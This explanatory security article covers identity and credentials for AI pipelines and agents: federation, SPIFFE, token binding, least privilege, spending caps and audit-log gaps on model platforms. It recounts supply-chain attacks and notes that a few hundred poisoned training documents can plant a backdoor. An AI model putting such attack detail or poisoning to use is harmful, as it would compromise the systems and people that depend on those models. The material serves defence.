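NIST's main project on AI agent identity is still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published on 5 February 2026, NIST asked basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether its identity should last beyond a single task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference notice that also mentions plans for a demonstration project.

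By November 2026, NIST had posted a summary of those comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting more, but had not posted a draft project description there. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) NIST staff followed the August blog post with another on 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 15 September, NIST (2026) published the final version of related guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which had still been a draft in August.

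The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on several relevant drafts. One of them, AIMS, is a proposal for agent identity that combines two older standards, SPIFFE and OAuth, with credentials that tie an agent to its owner. It is an individual submission to an IETF working group, and in April 2026 its section on security risks contained only "TODO Security".

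In August, NIST still described two other specifications as emerging: WIMSE, which extends workload identity across different systems, and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which builds on OAuth. NIST also pointed to Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents so that access narrows at each step, the check that Otsuka and colleagues found missing.

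## Replacing stored keys with short-lived credentials

A key that leaks onto a website stays there for 12 months on average, and a thief can use it as easily on the last day as on the first. A credential that expires within an hour is useless to almost everyone who finds it later. But the program needs a way to get each new credential, and if it uses a stored password, thieves will target the password instead. Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored password because the system that runs the program confirms the program's identity.

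### How a release job gets its token

Suppose the delivery company publishes a small Python library on PyPI, and a GitHub workflow builds and uploads each version. PyPI launched trusted publishing, its form of federation, for GitHub in April 2023 (PyPI, 2023) and later extended it to three other services.

A maintainer first registers a trusted publisher, a record on PyPI of which job may upload the library. For GitHub, the record contains the repository's owner and name, the workflow's filename and, optionally, an environment, none of which are secret. An environment is a named GitHub setting that can restrict which branches a job runs from or require a person to approve the job.

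When a release starts, the job requests an identity token from GitHub. GitHub adds claims about the job to the token, including the issuer (GitHub), the audience (PyPI), the repository, the workflow and the branch, then signs it with a private key that the job has no access to.

The job sends the identity token to PyPI, which verifies the signature and checks that GitHub issued the token and that its audience, the service it is meant for, is PyPI. Without the audience check, another service that the job had logged in to could reuse the job's token at PyPI. According to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, the registry then compares the token's claims with every registered trusted publisher. If it finds a match, it returns an upload token that lasts 15 minutes and works for every project with a matching publisher, so one release job can update several libraries.

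PyPI exchanges GitHub's identity token for one of its own, rather than accepting it directly, because leaks of its own tokens are easier to deal with. PyPI's tokens begin with a recognisable prefix, so GitHub can spot them in public code and PyPI can cancel them automatically. An identity token is harder to spot because it looks like random characters.

The same method works for publishing models. Since 8 June 2026, jobs on GitHub, GitLab and other build systems have been able to publish to Hugging Face without a stored token, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). The delivery company's build server could also stop using its Google key file. If GitHub doesn't run that server, the company can give it a certificate to exchange for short-lived Google credentials, as Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with X.509 certificates* describes.

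### Rules that admit the wrong job

PyPI compares separate fields, but many cloud customers write their own rule as a text pattern. The pattern usually checks the token's subject, a string that combines the repository name with details such as the branch. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* reports that these rules often accept any branch of a repository and, even more often, any repository in an organisation.

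| What the rule accepts | Who can get the credential |
|---|---|
| Any repository the company owns | Anyone who can run a workflow in one of them, including the trainee's experiments |
| One repository, any branch | Anyone who can push a branch to it |
| One repository, main branch only | Anyone who can get code into the main branch |
| One repository, through an environment with an approver | Anyone whose release the approver accepts |

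A broad pattern is harmless if another condition restricts access enough. In an example from OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, the subject can have any ending, but a separate condition requires the main branch, and a job must meet both. OpenAI still recommends exact matches.

Trusted publishing on PyPI and npm doesn't check which branch a workflow runs from unless the project uses an environment. On 1 June 2026, attackers exploited this to publish malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages on npm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how they used a maintainer's GitHub account to create temporary branches, because they couldn't push directly to the main branch, where changes needed review. Each temporary branch contained a counterfeit workflow with the same filename as the real one, and npm accepted its identity token. The nine branches that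 BoostSecurity timed existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

The packages had valid provenance attestations, which correctly recorded the temporary branches, but nobody had set up a check that packages came from a branch the project used for releases. BoostSecurity, which sells protection for developers' computers, had not seen the project's settings but inferred from the successful uploads that the project had not required an environment. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) also blames a compromised GitHub account, but does not discuss the publishing rule.

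Adnan Khan, a researcher quoted by BoostSecurity, complains that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token" (a PAT, or personal access token, is a stored key to a GitHub account). The complaint is fair for projects that publish without a GitHub environment. If the environment requires an independent approver, a thief with an ordinary contributor's PAT can't publish without approval.

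A rule can also admit a stranger if a company gives up its GitHub name and somebody else registers it. PyPI guards against this by also checking the owner's permanent ID number. It doesn't do this for GitLab, so a new owner of an abandoned GitLab name could publish to the old owner's PyPI project.

Cloud rules that compare only names have the same problem. GitHub (2026) therefore added ID numbers to the subject for repositories created after 15 July 2026. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

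GitHub's first attempt joined each name to its number with a hyphen, but names can also contain hyphens. A BoostSecurity researcher registered an organisation whose name matched another organisation's name, hyphen and number, so a cloud platform could not have told their tokens apart. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day and later replaced the hyphen with @, which names can't contain.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

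GitHub can vouch for the release job because it runs the job. For training jobs on its own cluster, the delivery company could use SPIRE, which *Who Governs the Machine?* describes as the reference implementation of the SPIFFE standard. SPIRE has a central server that signs certificates and an agent on each machine. (This agent is an ordinary background program, not an AI.)

A new machine's agent must first prove where it is running. On a rented machine, it can send the server an identity document signed by the cloud provider, and the server checks the signature. On the company's own hardware, it can use a security chip or a one-time joining code. The server then sends the agent a certificate and a list of the programs it may identify on that machine.

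When a training program starts, it contacts the agent without a password, through a channel that works only within the machine. The agent identifies the calling process through the operating system and gets the pod's namespace, service account and image from Kubernetes. It compares these details with entries that an administrator has registered. If an entry matches, the agent creates a private key, has the server sign a certificate for that key, and gives both to the program.

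The certificate uses the X.509 format, as website certificates do, but it contains a name such as `spiffe://delivery.example/training`. By default it lasts an hour, and the agent replaces it about halfway through. If an administrator deletes the entry, the renewals stop and the last certificate soon expires.

A SPIRE registration entry, like a GitHub trust rule, can be written too loosely. If it checks only the namespace, every pod in that namespace, including the trainee's, can get the training program's identity. An intruder who controls a whole machine can get the identity of every program registered to run on it, but SPIRE's server won't issue that machine the identities of programs assigned to other machines.

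### Binding a token to a private key

PyPI's upload token is a bearer token, so a thief can use it from any computer until it expires. Two internet standards, RFC 8705 and RFC 9449, describe how to bind a token to a private key instead.

RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS, in which both the server and the client present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. An ordinary secure connection requires this only of the server. When the training program requests an access token over mutual TLS, the login service puts a hash of the program's certificate into the token. The program later sends the token over another mutual TLS connection, and the receiving service checks that the hash matches the certificate presented there.

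Curity's *Harden OAuth Client Credentials with SPIFFE X509 SVIDs* describes binding access tokens to SPIFFE certificates, so that someone who intercepts a token can't use it. Each token contains a hash that matches only one certificate, so the program has to get a new token whenever SPIRE issues it a new certificate.

RFC 9449 defines DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which ties a token to the program's key pair without needing client certificates. The program creates the key pair, and the login service puts a hash of the public key into the token. With each request, the program sends a signed proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A service that checks all of these can reject a proof that a thief reuses at another address or sends a second time. DPoP also works through load balancers that end one secure connection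 and open another, a setup that can complicate mutual TLS. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so the secure connection still has to protect it.

A service can require a client certificate with every request without binding access tokens to particular certificates. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains how customers can require the certificate. A program can also use its certificate to get an access token, but OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* states that the token is not bound to that certificate. An outsider who stole the token would still need an accepted certificate, but a hostile program inside the company that already had one might be able to use another program's token. Google Cloud offers binding for programs that log in with certificates, according to its *Configure certificate-based access for Workload Identity Federation*.

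### How much a short lifetime saves

If a token lasts for *T* and a thief steals it at a random moment in that period, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. The average time left is *T*/2, or 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

If Jet Night's use of stolen keys cost one victim almost $1 million in eight hours, the victim lost an average of about $125,000 an hour, or $62,500 in 30 minutes. This is closer to a worst case than a typical loss. The attack on the Polish taxi company gives a firmer figure of about $9,300 an hour, or $4,650 in 30 minutes.

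Providers allow very different credential lifetimes. OpenAI's federated tokens last at most an hour. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* lets customers choose a lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, and the guided setup starts at ten minutes. Short-term keys for Amazon Bedrock last up to 12 hours, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Charges at $125,000 an hour | Charges at $9,300 an hour |
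|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | $10,400 | $775 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | $62,500 | $4,650 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | $750,000 | $55,800 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | $1.5 million | $111,600 |

These averages hold only if the theft happens at a random moment. Malware that runs when a job starts may get a token with nearly its whole lifetime left. Programs also replace tokens before they expire. Anthropic's software tries to do so two minutes early, which raises the average for a one-hour token to 31 minutes.

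A short lifetime does less to prevent other kinds of harm, because an attacker who is ready to use a fresh token can act before it expires. The TanStack attackers needed only six minutes, well within the 15 minutes that a PyPI token lasts. A thief could copy the delivery company's small model in two minutes. Expiry is most useful against someone who finds an old token in a log.

### What expiry does not stop

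An attacker who can run code inside a job may be able to request a new token whenever the old one expires. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that a weakness in a trusted workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential, and tells maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens". Until an identity token expires, an attacker who intercepts it can keep exchanging it for upload tokens. Anthropic limits this reuse by accepting most identity tokens only once.

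The TanStack attack worked from inside a job, and according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, the attackers did not modify the publishing workflow. Developers quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that a compromised workflow can get credentials for every package tied to its repository. PyPI and Nesbitt both recommend a separate publishing job that only fetches the finished files and uploads them.

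A stored secret earlier in the release process can also undo the benefit of short-lived credentials. In July 2026, attackers compromised packages from AsyncAPI, an open-source software project, by stealing a fixed token from its GitHub bot. According to Microsoft (2026), a badly configured workflow exposed the token by running code the attackers had proposed. The attackers used the token to push changes to branches that published automatically. The project's own workflows, which needed no stored npm token, then released the poisoned packages with valid signatures.

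The most serious failure would be the theft of an identity provider's signing key. The thief could create valid identity tokens for any job, with any expiry date, until services stopped accepting the key. In 2023 a China-based group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read email at more than 20 organisations.

Withdrawing a stolen key may not take effect immediately. OpenAI stores copies of providers' public keys for ten minutes, so it could accept forged tokens for up to ten minutes after the provider removes the key. If a customer uploaded the public keys by hand, OpenAI will keep accepting tokens signed with the stolen key until the customer updates the list.

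### Which model providers offer federation

Anthropic made federation generally available on 17 June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI offers it for its API and, in beta, for its coding tool Codex. OpenRouter limits it to customers on Business and Enterprise plans, according to its *Workload identity federation*, so customers on cheaper plans still need a fixed key.

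Google's Gemini API still requires a fixed key, although Google can quickly stop one of the newer auth keys if it detects a leak. Google also notes that auth key use doesn't appear in the usage metrics for service accounts, so an administrator who checks only those metrics could miss it. A company that calls Gemini through Google Cloud's Agent Platform can use a service account and federation instead.

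| Service | Alternative to a fixed key | Fixed keys that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Federation | Customers can create keys that never expire, unless their organisation sets a maximum |
| OpenAI | Federation | Ordinary API keys, and the key that its administration API requires |
| Gemini API | None, except through Google Cloud | Auth keys |
| Amazon Bedrock | Temporary AWS credentials or short-term keys | Long-term keys, which AWS recommends only for exploration |
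| OpenRouter | Federation on two plans | API keys |
| Hugging Face | Federation for build jobs | Access tokens |

Federation therefore seems realistic for a company that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it doesn't reduce what a program can do. By default, a federated token for Claude gives the same access as an ordinary workspace key, so a thief could spend the company's money just as quickly until the token expired.

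### Keys that survive the migration

A company usually can't switch every program at once, so providers let old and new credentials work side by side. Anthropic advises customers to set up federation while the old key is still in place, remove the key everywhere the program might find it, confirm that the program is using federation, and then delete the key.

Removing the key matters because Anthropic's software looks for an API key before it tries federation. If the delivery company sets up federation but leaves the key in the website's settings, the website will keep using the key. Everything will appear to work, but someone could still steal the key. OpenAI's Codex gives federation priority, but an unused key is still dangerous until somebody deletes it.

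In 2026, attackers took over the npm account of the main maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and used a long-lived token to publish infected versions. The project had set up trusted publishing for one branch, but SecurityWeek reports that its workflow also supplied a stored token, and npm uses the stored token when it receives both. VentureBeat notes that npm did not remove old tokens when a project adopted trusted publishing. Nothing rejected the infected versions for lacking the provenance record that trusted publishing would have produced.

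Blocking new keys doesn't cancel old ones. Google AI Studio, where developers create Gemini keys, began issuing only auth keys. According to Google's documentation, older keys kept working if their owners had restricted them, pending the September cut-off. Anthropic classes its workspace keys as legacy, but Anthropic's *Authentication* says they still work. A workspace key can also keep working after the employee who created it leaves, because it belongs to the workspace rather than to a person or service account.

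Since September 2025, AWS has let administrators write rules on whether users may create Bedrock keys, how long the keys last and which types are allowed (AWS, 2025). Such rules are useful because a long-term key never expires unless its creator sets an age limit, according to AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock*. Administrators still have to find and delete long-term keys created earlier.

Projects also need to remove outdated trusted publishers. PyPI attaches them to a project, so they remain after the maintainer who registered them leaves. According to npm, trusted publishers configured on its registry after 3 September 2026 use staged publishing by default, which requires a person to approve each release with a second authentication factor. Owners of older configurations have to turn this protection on themselves.

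The delivery company would still need its ticketing key, because the ticketing system accepts only fixed keys. It could keep the key in a secret store, replace it regularly and, if the ticketing firm allows it, restrict its use to the import program's network address.

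## Splitting identities and limiting what each can do

Federation shortens the time a thief can use a stolen credential, but until the credential expires, the thief can do everything the identity is allowed to do. Engineers try to limit what the thief can do by following the principle of least privilege, giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. Trimming an identity's own permissions may not be enough, because it may also be able to act as other identities.

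### Measuring the blast radius

An engineer can measure an identity's blast radius by drawing the system as a graph in which each identity and each resource is a point. An arrow from an identity to a resource means the identity can use that resource, and an arrow from one identity to another means the first can act as the second. The blast radius is everything an intruder can reach by starting at the stolen identity and following the arrows.

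Let *P(i)* be the permissions that administrators have granted directly to identity *i*. Let *R(i)* be the set containing *i* and every identity it can act as, directly or through others. The blast radius of *i* is the union of *P(j)* over every *j* in *R(i)*, so a permission counts once even if several identities hold it.

Suppose the delivery company's pipeline has four stages (ingest, train, register and serve) and five stores (raw data, training set, checkpoints, registry and logs). If one account runs all four stages and can read and write every store, it has ten permissions, and an intruder who breaks into any stage gets all ten.

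The company could instead give each stage its own account, which reads one store and writes to the next. The ingest account would read raw data and write to the training set, and the serving account would read the registry and write to the logs. An attacker who broke into one stage would then gain two permissions.

| Arrangement | Ingest account stolen | Training account stolen | Registering account stolen | Serving account stolen |
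|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared account | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four separate accounts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate, but the training account may act as the registering account | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

An engineer might add the extra arrow in the last row so that a training job can register its own model when it finishes, but this doubles the blast radius of the account that runs the least predictable code in the pipeline. If every account could act as the next one, an attacker who stole the ingest account would get eight permissions, almost as many as with the shared account.

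*TAC* (2023) describes such a chain in a breach that exposed over 100 million customer records. A service took on one role, used it to take on another, and so gained permission to read the stored files.

In *CloudLens*, Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024) model cloud accounts with the same two kinds of arrow, and add permissions that let an identity create new arrows. An account that can attach policies to a group, for instance, may have a much larger blast radius than its current arrows show. According to *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), no cloud record lists an identity's effective access, so someone has to compute it from the identity's policies, the resources' policies and the conditions attached to them.

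The calculation can show which arrows are worth removing. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, studied an organisation with nearly 200,000 machines. They sampled 1,000 machines at random, and from 981 of them an intruder could have taken over more than 1,000 others by using the accounts of people logged in along the way. Their software proposed arrows to cut, and after ten rounds only 41 starting points in 1,000 were still that dangerous.

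Simpler rules did much worse. Taking administrator rights away from the groups with the most members and machines left 503 dangerous starting points, and restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left 776. The researchers calculated these results for one organisation's graph and did not report how the changes worked in practice. The results are still a good reason to look at the whole graph before deciding which permissions to cut.

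### What the count leaves out

With separate accounts, an attacker who steals the ingest account gets only two permissions, but one of them allows writing to the training set. The training account will use its own legitimate access to read any poisoned records, and their effects will pass through the checkpoints and the registry into the live model. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

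To see this danger, the company needs another graph that follows the data, with arrows from each store to the programs that read it and from each program to whatever it writes. In this graph, the ingest account can influence four of the five stores. The company has to check the data between stages, because splitting identities doesn't help when the pipeline is supposed to pass data along.

Counting permissions also treats them all as equally dangerous, although writing to the registry can change the live model and reading it cannot. Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. In an example from Kazdagli and colleagues, a stolen account can write to a bucket of sensitive data and act as a role that manages encryption keys. With both permissions, a thief can encrypt the data with a key the owner doesn't have and demand a ransom.

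### How far permissions exceed use

Security vendors publish many of the figures on excess permissions, but university researchers have also measured them in public code. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analysed 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs short functions on demand. They worked out from the code which permissions each application needed. The applications needed 1,896 permissions in total, but their developers had granted 538,390.

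Those totals are a poor measure of a typical application, because about 98% of the granted permissions belonged to 184 applications whose policies used wildcards, patterns such as `s3:*` that grant every action on a service. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Just under half of the applications had more than they needed.

Many policies also covered too many resources. In 354 applications, at least one applied to every resource in the account. Twelve applications could switch off logs, delete alarms or otherwise interfere with monitoring, though none needed to.

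The study also offers some support for splitting identities. Yeboah-Duako and Datta estimate that 74% of permissions were unnecessary in the 699 applications where all functions shared one policy, compared with 41% in the 52 applications with a separate policy for each function. Part of the difference may arise because developers who write separate policies are more careful in general.

None of this measures machine-learning pipelines directly, and small open-source projects may be less careful than companies. The method can also underestimate what an application needs, because it misses some indirect calls. The researchers tested for this by running sample applications with trimmed policies. In a local imitation of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before, and they attributed only one failure to a missing permission.

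GitHub's build jobs have a similar problem, because every step in a job shares one token. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, estimate that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in popular repositories were overprivileged. They count a job as overprivileged if even one step doesn't use every permission the job has. When they ran 39 of the flagged jobs, 38 met this definition, but only 14 did once they ignored permission to read material that was already public. The 46.3% therefore probably includes many jobs whose excess permissions only let them read public material.

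*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows analysed declared no permissions. Those workflows get the repository's default, which can include write access to most of the repository.

Moazen and colleagues built a tool that keeps a job's real token away from its steps and forwards only the requests that each step's policy allows, in effect splitting the job's identity into several. It blocked all ten attacks they tried and slowed steps by 7.9% on average. Developers can get part of the benefit without the tool by putting untrusted steps in a separate job, but the jobs must then pass files to each other explicitly.

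### Controls that block an intruder's next step

Narrow roles remove arrows from the graph. Other controls make the remaining arrows harder to use or stop someone from adding new ones.

#### Choosing and attaching identities

A company can start by replacing its cloud platform's default accounts, such as the one Google gives AI agents, with its own accounts that have narrow roles.

Cloud providers can change their ready-made roles without the customer doing anything. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 AWS accidentally gave a role for its support staff permission to read stored files, though the role was meant to show them only descriptions of resources. A company that writes its own roles avoids such changes, but has to update the roles itself.

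Next, the company should limit who may attach each account to a job, which on AWS means restricting `iam:PassRole`. AWS issues a security warning for a policy that allows this permission for every role.

An example policy in AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* lets a user pass only roles whose names begin with a certain prefix. This is convenient, but listing the exact roles is safer because anyone who can create roles could give a powerful one a matching name.

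An organisation-wide ceiling limits the permissions that administrators of individual accounts can hand out. AWS calls its two types service control policies and resource control policies. A ceiling grants no permissions itself, and a request succeeds only if both the identity's role and the ceiling allow it. If the delivery company's ceiling forbids everyone in the training account from switching off logs, an intruder who becomes an administrator there can't get around the rule by editing a role. The intruder would need the credentials of a person or program that manages the ceiling.

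#### Network perimeters and outbound filtering

A network perimeter makes a storage service check where a request comes from as well as which identity sent it. If the delivery company's registry accepts requests only from the company's cloud network, a thief who copies a token to a computer outside that network can't use it there to download the model, but could still use it from a machine inside.

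Outbound filtering restricts the addresses a job can contact. Malware in a training job may then find the job's credentials but be unable to send them to the attacker. Training code often downloads libraries and models from the internet, so the company would have to provide internal copies or approve each outside source.

Attackers can also send stolen data to approved addresses. Moazen and colleagues describe malicious npm packages that, in 2026, took GitHub tokens from the jobs that ran them and used the tokens to save stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories. A filter that allowed GitHub would not have stopped this. A job that is allowed to contact a cloud storage service could upload files to an attacker's bucket there unless the perimeter also restricts which buckets the job can use.

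#### Quotas and spending caps

Quotas and spending caps limit the bill when a thief gets in. A quota slows the thief down, and a hard cap stops paid usage when spending reaches a set amount. An alert only sends a message, which may go unread over a weekend.

Cloud companies have only recently offered hard spending caps widely. AWS announced its cap in September 2026 but was still releasing it to a limited number of customers in October, according to *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026). InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that Google's caps cover four services, including the Gemini API and the Agent Platform. The software vendor Torii says OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Torii also notes that each company's cap covers only its own services.

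Spending caps can take effect late. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for Gemini project caps, and customers pay for any usage in the meantime. Ten minutes would cost about $1,550 at the rate charged during the attack on the Polish taxi company, and nearly $21,000 at $125,000 an hour, the high estimate for the Jet Night case.

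Even so, a spending cap that takes effect late is far better than none. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post on Google's developer forum, charges averaged about €4,150 an hour, so a cap that took effect ten minutes late would have allowed roughly €700 in charges beyond the limit. According to a reply in that thread, the lowest paid tier now has a default limit of $250 a month. Another customer complains in *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* that charges reached €1,006.55 despite a €600 limit.

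Like a quota, a cap lets a thief interrupt the owner's service by using it up. The interruption lasts until the owner raises the cap or the month ends. Putting the website and experiments in separate projects, each with its own cap, would at least prevent a thief from shutting down the website with a key stolen from an experiment.

#### Approving releases

The company can require a second person to approve a model before it goes live. A thief who controls the account that registers models could then put an altered model in the registry, but couldn't get it onto the website without that approval. The approver should get the hash recorded at the end of training and the model's test results. The serving program also has to check that the model it loads has the approved hash.

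This protection fails if a program in the pipeline can give the approval. In a copy of the repository for three.js, a graphics library, Moazen and colleagues used a compromised step's write access to approve and merge a change. So the permission to approve must belong to an identity that no job can act as.

#### Keys released only to attested hardware

Someone who can read the registry can normally copy the model. Encrypting the weights prevents this only if that person can't also get the decryption key. A company can set up a key service to release the key only to a server that proves what software it is running.

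When the server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software and includes it in a signed report called an attestation. The key service verifies the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. If both checks succeed, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only that server can open. The hardware must also hide the server's memory from the machine's administrators, who could otherwise copy the decrypted weights.

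A thief with a stolen storage credential would then get only encrypted files. But attestation doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder run code inside it, or if the intruder can add a version to the approved list. Every software update changes the hash, so a server won't get the key until somebody approves the new version. For the delivery company's complaint model, this is probably more work than the weights are worth. Attestation makes more sense for a developer whose weights cost millions to produce.

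### Writing policies from logs

To write a narrow role, an administrator has to know what the program needs. AWS has more than 20,000 separate actions, according to *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), so few people could list the right ones from memory. Administrators commonly run the program with a broad role for a while, record its requests, and write a policy that allows only those requests.

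In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (2024), D'Antoni, Ding and others, most of them AWS employees, tested an automatic privilege-reduction tool on 11 roles that colleagues had volunteered. Using three months of logs, the tool removed 76% of the permitted actions on average.

The researchers also tested whether a policy based on the early part of a log would allow the later requests. For one role, a policy based on the first 10% of the log allowed only 62% of all requests, because the program created resources during that period and didn't delete them or move data until later. Policies based on the first half of each log allowed every request for all 11 roles.

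That result is less reassuring for rare jobs, because a task that didn't run during those three months was also missing from the test. *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* gives a 90-day maximum for AWS's own log-based tool, and a job that runs once a year has about a one-in-four chance of falling within any given 90 days. The delivery company might build a policy in spring, see everything work for months, and find in December that the annual retraining job can't read last year's complaints. It would be even worse to discover a missing permission while restoring a backup after a disaster.

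A longer observation period doesn't fully solve the problem. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treat a policy as a prediction that can be wrong by granting permissions nobody uses or denying permissions somebody needs. They tested policies on 16 months of AWS logs from 38 users. A 30-day observation period scored slightly better than a 60-day one, perhaps because the longer logs included work that people had stopped doing.

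The AWS tool has some gaps that matter for machine learning. AWS says the tool can't identify individual actions on stored files, although reading and writing files is most of what a training pipeline does. The tool also never includes `iam:PassRole` in the policies it generates, so a program that starts training jobs would fail until somebody added that permission. And it counts denied requests, so an administrator should check that the proposed policy doesn't include permissions that an intruder tried and failed to use.

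Reading the program's code avoids the problem of rare jobs, because the code for the annual retraining is there all year. Filieri and colleagues, who also work for AWS, built a tool that does this, and its policies were sufficient for nine of ten test applications. But the tool doesn't work out which buckets a program uses and fills in wildcards instead. At the delivery company, an unedited policy would let the training account read all five stores if they were all buckets. An administrator could take the list of actions from the code and the bucket names from the logs, then ask the program's owner about anything that runs less than once a quarter.

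### What tight permissions cost

People usually discover a missing permission when a job fails. On a website, someone will notice within minutes, but a training job may run for hours before it fails to save a checkpoint. Monitoring permissions can also make jobs fail. When Moazen and colleagues used GitHub's own tool to record which permissions jobs needed, 11 jobs that otherwise worked failed, most of them after losing their connection to GitHub.

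Tight permissions can also slow research, because data scientists often don't know in advance which data or services they will need. D'Antoni and colleagues accept that loose policies help developers move quickly early on. But developers may never return to tighten them, which Filieri and colleagues describe as long-lived "security debt".

Policies also become outdated. In one application that Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined, 517 of 570 permissions were for a deployment tool that the running program didn't need. Another had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called. Parisel (2026) adds in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* that these identities' permissions change in recurring patterns, so a single review can miss an identity that repeatedly gains extra access.

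Controls can also interfere with each other. An AWS service for managing many accounts protects its central logs with an organisation-wide limit on permissions, which prevents the policy tool from using those logs.

The delivery company could avoid much of this burden by giving data scientists broad permissions in a separate project for experiments. That project would contain anonymised complaints, have a low spending cap, and have no identity that can write to the live registry. When an experiment is ready for regular use, its owner would write a narrow role for it and set a date to review that role.

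## Detecting misuse and cutting off a stolen identity

A narrow role limits what a thief can do with the training account's token, but it doesn't help the delivery company notice the theft. The thief presents a valid credential and makes requests the account is allowed to make. To detect the theft, the company needs logs detailed enough to distinguish the thief's requests from the training job's, and it must have turned on that logging beforehand.

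### What a log has to record

Suppose the log shows that the training account read the training set at 3 a.m. The account does that every night, so the entry alone means little. An unfamiliar network address in the entry suggests that somebody has copied the token. If the entry also identifies the key or token, the company knows which one to cancel. If another account was impersonating the training account, investigators need a record of the original caller to find where the intruder started. Google Cloud keeps that record in a separate field and tells investigators to search the field for any compromised identity that could impersonate others.

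The scheduler can give each job its own session name, which AWS includes in its logs, so that a request can be traced to one job. Callers can also attach labels, such as a team's name, to requests to Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* notes that these labels are the only part of the log entry that the caller supplies, so a thief could write another team's name there.

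Fixed keys make it harder to tell from the logs who sent a request. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, every request made with a standard API key appears under the one service account bound to that key. The log still shows the address the request came from. Keys for "express mode", a simplified way of calling Google's models, produce no audit logs that the customer can see.

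### Logs that the main platforms leave off

| Service | Recorded by default | Off until the customer acts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Platform | Changes, such as uploading a model or starting a job | Who called a model and from where; prompts and answers |
| Amazon Bedrock, `bedrock-runtime` address | Who called a model and from where | Prompts and answers |
| Amazon Bedrock, `bedrock-mantle` address | Changes to projects and fine-tuning jobs | Who called a model and from where |
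| Azure OpenAI | Usage totals and administrative activity | Logs of individual requests |

Under the default settings described in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, the delivery company would have a record if a thief replaced its model, but not if the thief called the model a million times or listed the conversations its agents had stored.

On Bedrock, the gap in the audit log depends on which of two addresses a program calls. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that model calls through the newer address appear in the log only if the customer turns on a type of logging that costs extra. Alerts that search for the older address's service name will miss these calls. A company that never uses the newer address should still log calls to it, because a thief whose stolen credential works there can use it to leave fewer records.

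Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* says that Azure doesn't store detailed logs until the customer creates a setting for them. Even then, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, the default logging omits users' prompts and the model's responses. Capturing them requires another Azure service.

A company may have good reason not to keep every prompt, since the log becomes another store of customers' complaints to protect. If it keeps them on Google's platform, the prompt log omits the caller's identity and address, so investigators have to match its entries with those in the audit log.

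Intruders can also turn off logging. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock model invocations disabled* describes an alert for this, which seems worth having because administrators rarely have a reason to delete the logging setting.

### Signals, and why research traffic hides them

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, Elastic, which sells security monitoring, published a list of alerts that might catch a similar attack. Several concern the use of stolen credentials:

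- a long-lived key arriving from an address that has never used it
- one temporary token in use at several addresses
- a program asking AWS which identity it is running as, for the first time
- a burst of reads of Kubernetes Secrets

Requests to check a credential's identity and permissions are useful signs of misuse, because a thief has to find out what the credential can do, whereas the program's author already knew. Calls to unfamiliar models are another sign. The delivery company's website uses one language model, so a request made with its key to list all the others would be odd.

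Some patterns of misuse are easy to miss unless investigators compare identities. Datadog Security Labs tracked a campaign in which attackers used stolen tokens from dozens of legitimate GitHub accounts to send requests to a single organisation within a few minutes.

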